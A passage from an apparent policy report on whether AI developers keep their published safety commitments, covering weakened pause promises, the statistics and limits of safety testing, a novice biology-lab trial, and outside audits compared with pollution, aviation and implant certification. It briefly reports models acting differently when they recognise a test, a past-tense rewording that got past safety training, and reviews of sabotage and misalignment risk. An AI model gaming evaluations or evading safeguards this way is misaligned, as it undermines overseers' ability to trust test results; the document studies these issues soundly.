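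Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a report when the model went into full production. Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. One governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, according to TIME, and concluded that the model showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new pages mentioned outside testers without naming them.

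In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and say when they did their work. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, said that labelling a model "experimental" was like a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

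Google denied breaking any promise. In April a spokesperson told Fortune that the charge was "inaccurate", and in August the company said it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also finally named some of its testers: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that the UK institute received the model only after its public release.

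PauseAI's briefing makes two charges under the Seoul text. The weaker one is that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I by reporting so late. Paragraph I covers assessing a model before release, which Google says it did. Companies also promised at Seoul to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline. An outsider can fairly complain that a safety report is of little use a month after hundreds of millions of people have received the model, but it is harder to identify wording that Google violated.

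The stronger charge concerns paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk. Google could have met this by saying that no government had tested the model before release. Instead it declined to answer reporters who asked, and gave a full answer only after five months and a letter from 60 legislators. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, so Google can say that it eventually complied, but that is a very weak defence when the promise was to be open.

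Google may have had a bigger problem with its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Fortune (2025) wrote that the promise "almost certainly" covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's advertising supports that view.

That spring, other developers also used their own definitions in this way. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Its safety report for Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, came 22 days late, the same delay as Google's. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one for Gemini. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's director in Britain, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because its AI laboratory is in London.

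### xAI's late framework

xAI had only a draft framework in February 2025, when the Paris deadline fell. It published the final version in August. In between, in July, it released Grok 4, and it did so without a model card.

At Seoul, the companies promised to set their limits in advance. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. xAI released the model and then, in August, finalised the framework without those thresholds. The draft was not yet in force, so xAI broke no rule of its own by releasing the model, but this order of events is close to the opposite of what the companies had promised.

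xAI loosened other wording between the two versions. In February it planned to have outside teams test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency became a statement that xAI "may notify" them. None of this shows why the company made the changes. It may have decided that the old thresholds measured the wrong things, but it published no clear explanation.

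### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise to stop. The company later called it a first-of-its-kind commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy affected at least one release, that of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Staff could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower threshold for weapons, so they switched on stronger protections as a precaution. That precaution and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are among the better evidence that following its own rules can put a developer at a disadvantage.

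Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone if safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which one company's pause does little good if its competitors carry on. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried about a "frog-boiling effect". Without a clear line, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any single release seeming to be the point at which to stop.

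Anthropic has also been revising its policy more often. METR's archive has four versions from the policy's first two and a half years and five more from 2026.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. These four companies were among the six that had conditions for halting both development and deployment at the end of 2025. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

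The changes took different forms:

- OpenAI gave itself a marginal-risk clause in April 2025.
- Google DeepMind, in the institute's view, has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta had written that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Reviewers for the institute judged that it too had since retreated.

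Google DeepMind loosened several other parts of its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 defined one threshold for AI research as speeding up progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 kept the word "substantially" but dropped the number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that might review a decision with the "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

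The companies mainly defend themselves by pointing to competition, as they do for their marginal-risk clauses. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This worry is reasonable, but once every company makes its restraint depend on the others', any company that weakens its commitments gives the rest a reason to do the same. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

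Anthropic drew the most public criticism. On 18 November 2026, shortly before its planned share offering, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its dropped promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. They included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

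Four months earlier, Tegmark's institute had given Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies. The two judgements are compatible because the best of the nine can still be unsafe. The statement is evidence that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but their signatures add no information about what the company has done. Anthropic's critics and defenders broadly agree on the facts of the February revision but disagree about whether the company was entitled to make it.

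### Does an explained revision break the pledge?

The Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" if the companies tell the public and give their reasons. All twelve frameworks also included a procedure for updates, so readers could not assume they were permanent.

On a plain reading, Google DeepMind and xAI fall short of that standard because they published their new versions without clearly explaining why they had weakened particular promises. Anthropic gave the fullest explanation, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that companies can revise their policies openly. It is a little odd that Anthropic has still received the most criticism, although it also had the strongest promise to withdraw.

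Giving reasons may still not be enough. The companies reserved the right to revise their commitments because the science was young, which would cover discoveries such as an old test measuring the wrong thing. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause was about its competitors. It could reply that it had learned since 2023 that other developers and governments would not follow its example. But competition was foreseeable, and a promise to stop alone is mainly useful when others won't stop.

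A second objection is that the right to revise covers how a company keeps the commitments, not the commitments themselves. One of those commitments is not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds it has set. If a company could drop that commitment by publishing an explanation, the commitment would require nothing more than the explanation.

Anthropic has a fairly good answer. The Seoul definitions allow marginal-risk clauses, which set a company's limit by the risk that it adds to the world. A company with such a limit can carry on when its rivals do and still truthfully say that it has not crossed the limit. On that reading, the February policy is consistent with the Seoul text. But the promise to stop then hardly ever applies to any company except the leader. Anthropic does still promise to delay in some circumstances if it is clearly ahead.

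Anthropic's policy revision probably did not break the Seoul commitments by itself. Anthropic would break them if it released a model after concluding that it could not keep the risk below its own threshold, and nobody has shown that it has done this. But it did abandon its own stricter promise from 2023. Explaining why a promise has become inconvenient doesn't ordinarily release people from it, even if the explanation is honest and the new policy is wiser. Outsiders can reasonably give less weight to the next such promise, from Anthropic or anyone else.

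Timing is a more practical way to judge whether a company loosened a limit because it had learned something or because the change was convenient. A company that loosens a limit long before any model comes near it has less to gain than one that does so just before a launch. The Seoul text doesn't require a gap between loosening a limit and launching a model. Anthropic reworded its higher biology threshold on 26 May 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fourteen days later. The new wording may well be better, but a rule applying looser limits only to models whose training starts after the change would have removed the suspicion that the timing was convenient.

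Some of these promises now have legal force in California, where the state can penalise a large developer for violating its own published framework. It is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation, and a court could enforce very little against a company that wrote "may" instead of "will". Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet its duties under California and EU law, so it can withdraw a promise from its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document that regulators would hold it to.

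## Whether a developer's own tests can be relied on

Even an honest company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because its tests may have missed the danger. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and good tests are hard to build. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody designed.

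Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder than showing that it is above one. A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or only that the testers used the wrong method.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help with something dangerous, and it never helps. If the model's true rate of helping were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so statisticians would call 3% the 95% upper bound. With no successes in n independent trials, the bound is roughly 3/n. A result of 0 out of 100 is therefore still consistent with a model that helps 3 times in 100, and someone who asked such a model 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting help at least once.

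More trials lower the bound on the failure rate, to 0.03% after 10,000 trials with no failures. The strictest level on the safety engineers' scale allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a safeguard meets it. Software can send a model that many prompts overnight, but no company can watch 30,000 people attempt laboratory work.

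The trials also have to be independent. If the 100 requests are really ten requests, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings nearly always get the same answer, the testers have closer to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Even a very low bound applies only to the kinds of prompts and tools that the testers tried. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donors' records and gets through 10,000 tests without leaking any. The charity might claim that it saw no leak in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that the agent will not leak records in use, or that it cannot leak them. The tests give little support to the last two claims unless they resemble real use, and no number of tests could establish that a leak is impossible. A developer that certifies a model as safe to release makes a claim about real use, where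 some users will look for a request that makes the model fail.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is testers' term for trying to bring out everything a model can do. They may write better prompts, connect the model to search engines and specialist software, allow it many attempts, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. A determined attacker could spend months using these same methods.

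Weak elicitation makes a model more likely to pass, because most of the ways to skimp on it make the model look less capable. A tester who gives up after a day or forgets to connect a tool will record a lower score. Even in an honest team, somebody will probably check an alarmingly high score for mistakes, but few people will ask for another fortnight to try to raise a comfortably low score when the launch is next week.

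The result also depends on who is using the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They still did worse than the models alone, so they weren't using all of the models' ability. For a threshold about helping novices, it isn't obvious whether a developer should count how much the model helped novices during the test or how much it might help them with practice.

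### The trial with 153 novices

The most thorough public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025, and it came close to the experiment that OpenAI's biology threshold seems to require. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access without AI and 77 to have internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

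Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

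Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The results for separate tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, mostly lean the other way:

| Task | Completed with internet only | Completed with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
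| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

Most people who forecast the result expected AI to help much more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 40%.

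The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that it could hardly have detected a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes some harm, no effect and more than a doubling.

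The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, according to the formula the researchers used to plan it. That is more than four times as many as they had. They had planned for much higher success rates because their pilot tests made the tasks look easier than they were.

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial. Much of the support came from the industry under test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum also had a representative on the advisory board, and staff at six AI developers helped design and run the study. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure of success in advance and had an independent statistician assign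 the groups. These safeguards would have made it hard for a funder to get a reassuring answer by interfering.

### How quickly the result aged

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrating on the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. That made it look as though most had failed because of poor lab technique.

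But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Many of the others had gone wrong at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They expect a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

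So the best evidence that AI gave beginners little help in the laboratory comes from older models, and newer ones are better at one of the things that held the beginners back. The forecasters had greatly overestimated the 2025 result. After seeing it, they predicted that in a repeat of the study only 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks even with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

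Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and the published paper, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. If Active Site had begun an identical trial of Claude Mythos 5 on the day of its release in June 2026, the results would arrive around February 2027, when the model would be two versions out of date.

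Money is a minor obstacle for companies of this size. LAB-Bench, the public set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, more than the trial did. Righetti thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such studies. He proposes trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests before each release are reliable. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found a problem with a model already on sale. He notes that this makes sense only if the company can reverse its decision to release the model, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

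Trials would be even harder for thresholds that involve experts, such as the one Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 not to have reached. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and researchers can't easily define success at a task nobody has done before.

### From a test score to a risk

Companies mostly rely on quicker tests, which have their own problems. *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, found flaws that undermine the conclusions people draw from these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most authoritative survey of the evidence and had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

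Part of the gap arises because many tests measure the wrong thing. A model can often get a multiple-choice question right by a shortcut, so its score overstates what it knows. Unlike weak elicitation, this error makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Other problems appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

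Red-teaming is more flexible than a fixed test, but its results depend on who is in the team, what their instructions are and how many rounds of attack they make. Bengio and colleagues warn that the "absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low".

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed, so readers don't know how much to discount the results.

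Even a perfect measurement of ability would not establish how much risk that ability creates. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap. Parry and colleagues made one of the few attempts to quantify it. They asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the trial's result. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. These are educated guesses, but a company that declares its residual risk acceptable relies on the same kind of guess, usually without writing down the number.

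### What an outside judge would fix

Some of these faults come from bias, and a disinterested judge would correct them. Selective reporting is the clearest case. A model that gives dangerous help 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent trials without doing so. If its developer runs the test in ten different ways and publishes only the best result, the chance that at least one run is clean rises to about 39%. The published figure would be accurate, but readers could not rely on it to conclude that the model is safe. An outsider could avoid this problem by fixing the method beforehand or seeing all ten results.

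An outside judge could also insist that the developer try harder to elicit the model's capabilities, since the judge loses nothing if the launch is delayed. It could also refuse to interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's favor.

But independence does not make up for a small sample or make a quiz measure laboratory skill. The researchers who ran the novices' trial had no model to sell, registered their main measure in advance and did not tell the assessors who had used AI, yet their result was compatible with any effect from slight harm to more than a doubling. A government running the same trial with the same 153 people would have been just as uncertain.

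Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that giving outsiders access does not guarantee useful results. Steph Batalis, a biologist by training, suggests treating every safety test as an experiment and asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026).

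Moving the judgement to a more independent body would remove the bias, which is worthwhile, but that body would still often have to say "we don't know". Critics of self-certification sometimes write as if the move would remove the uncertainty too. Policy must settle what happens in those cases, and that decision may affect safety as much as the choice of judge does.

### Safeguards before proof

Developers reply that if they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can treat it as though it had. Several did so in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 is one example. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

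The trial's results could lead a company to opposite decisions, depending on whether it requires evidence to add safeguards or to leave them off. Suppose its threshold is a doubling of novices' success. If the company adds safeguards only once it has good evidence of a doubling, the pooled estimate of 1.4 gives it no reason to act. If it adds them unless it has ruled out a doubling, it must add them here, because the plausible range runs up to 2.6.

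Righetti also wants safeguards in place before any trial shows an urgent need for them. He points out that the classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and that using them early gives a company time to reduce false alarms.

This reply is good but incomplete. It replaces the argument that a model is unable to do harm with the argument that safeguards would prevent the harm, which Stelling and colleagues list as a separate kind of safety case. The developer then has to test the safeguards, and a test that finds no way around them has the same limits as a test that finds no dangerous capability.

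Precaution also works only where a company has suitable safeguards ready and can use them without too much commercial harm. Screening conversations about pathogens drives away some customers and blocks some harmless requests. If the precaution delayed a flagship model by a year, the company would have a much stronger reason to decide that its tests were conclusive and the precaution unnecessary. The company also chooses when to take the precaution. Anthropic has taken it at its lower biology threshold but relied on its own judgement at the higher one.

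## Whether outside judges do better

An outsider usually has less reason than a developer to pass a dangerous model, but that helps only if outsiders also judge more accurately. Nobody has tested this by experiment on AI companies, but economists have tested it on factories, and investigators have examined two notorious certification failures, one in aviation and one in medicine. Outsiders have also reviewed AI developers, but the record is small.

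### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

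Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under a reformed system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

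- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned half as much again as the least accurate ones.

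Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, while the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, when only 19% were. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

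Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come from bringing in more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, or 0.14 lower with the most extreme 0.5% of readings capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which saves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut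 off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator with the power to punish them was likely to act on the results.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. A central pool, for instance, does little good if plants can still shop around for a lenient auditor.

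The six companies in the White House accord are choosing their own auditors, and the accord provides no other source of money to pay them. Gujarat's old system was similar. The FRONTIER Act would add auditor licences that the government could withdraw, but Gujarat had those too, and most of its auditors' reports were still unreliable. The bill's provision for a fresh government-ordered assessment looks more promising because it resembles the colleges' repeat readings.

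However, the colleges could sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, no measurement can show which is wrong, so nobody could tie their pay to accuracy. A second team could still repeat tests with clear results, such as attacks on a model's safeguards.

Spot checks also work best when there are many reports. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated, while an AI evaluator who writes two misleading reports a year has a 36% chance. Because there are so few frontier models, a regulator would have to repeat most of the evaluations.

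### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

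The US House Transportation Committee concluded in its final report, in September 2020, that this delegation had created conflicts of interest that endangered the public. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

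The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the safety documents did not fully reflect the change.

Boeing's delegates, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, judged their own employer's product. AI developers also often keep changing a model while testers are working on it, much as Boeing made a late change to MCAS. But the FAA had detailed written requirements and the legal power to refuse a certificate, and the Seoul commitments give nobody either. The case is a warning about government review as much as about self-certification, because the FAA had every formal power it needed and still approved the plane, since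 it depended on Boeing for information.

The response to the second crash offers some support for judges from other countries. China grounded the plane the next day, 11 March 2019, and the European Union followed on 12 March, but the FAA waited until 13 March. Before the crashes, however, nearly all foreign regulators had relied largely on the FAA's certification, so having dozens of national authorities gave passengers little extra protection.

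### A certifier that never tested the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women received PIP's implants. In Europe, a manufacturer of such devices hires one of several dozen private certifiers, called notified bodies. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

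According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010, the French medical devices agency inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures and uncovered the fraud, for which PIP's founder went to prison.

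The court held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must investigate once it has evidence that something may be wrong. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about faults in how it made saline implants. This doesn't prove that the agency would have caught the fraud in PIP's silicone implants, which were a different product. Still, officials whom PIP had neither chosen nor paid found serious faults while the certifier it had hired was letting it continue.

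TÜV Rheinland mainly assessed PIP's design documents and quality system, much as a compliance reviewer would assess a developer's paperwork. Homewood and colleagues' minimalist review would be especially vulnerable to the same trick. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Surprise visits could also help with AI, for example by revealing which safeguards are switched on or whether staff are using an undisclosed model.

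The comparison is limited because PIP lied about a physical fact that a chemist could check, while critics of AI developers mostly worry about biased judgement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its review of a later report, from February 2026, shows what an outside reader can catch. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already topped out most of the company's automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

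METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identified several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level.

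Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Checking only the alarming answers tends to make a model look safer, even if everyone involved is honest.

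METR also disputed the argument itself, saying a model could be dangerous without completely automating research. If it ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible sign that the model was automating a field of science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and published a second version of its review that reflected the correction.

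Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with the survey questions and some results of its internal monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not do so or remove anything. The review took about two months, and the model was already on sale, so METR could not have influenced its release.

METR does test some models before launch, though in less depth. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR can afford this because it has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, it would survive losing a client, but it still needs a developer's permission to see anything private.

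### Deeper access and more redaction

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review of the next risk report, from August 2026, but had not used it when Mowshowitz commented on the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto but did not use it.

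METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic shared figures on how it trains its models, internal forecasts and benchmark scores for internal models, and let METR interview staff. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

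*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold Anthropic set, a doubling of speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

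Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR has no model to sell.

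Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone relies on private judgement. She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

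Anthropic has since improved its terms. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. None of the twelve safety frameworks SaferAI examined had promised outsiders that freedom. But the heavy redactions in November show that a company that gives up its veto can still keep much of the evidence from the public.

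Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Under its own criteria for independence, evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is so large that it could easily do without Anthropic's fees, but it would have more to lose than METR from a quarrel with Anthropic.

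Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR access for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. METR said that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Government tests before release

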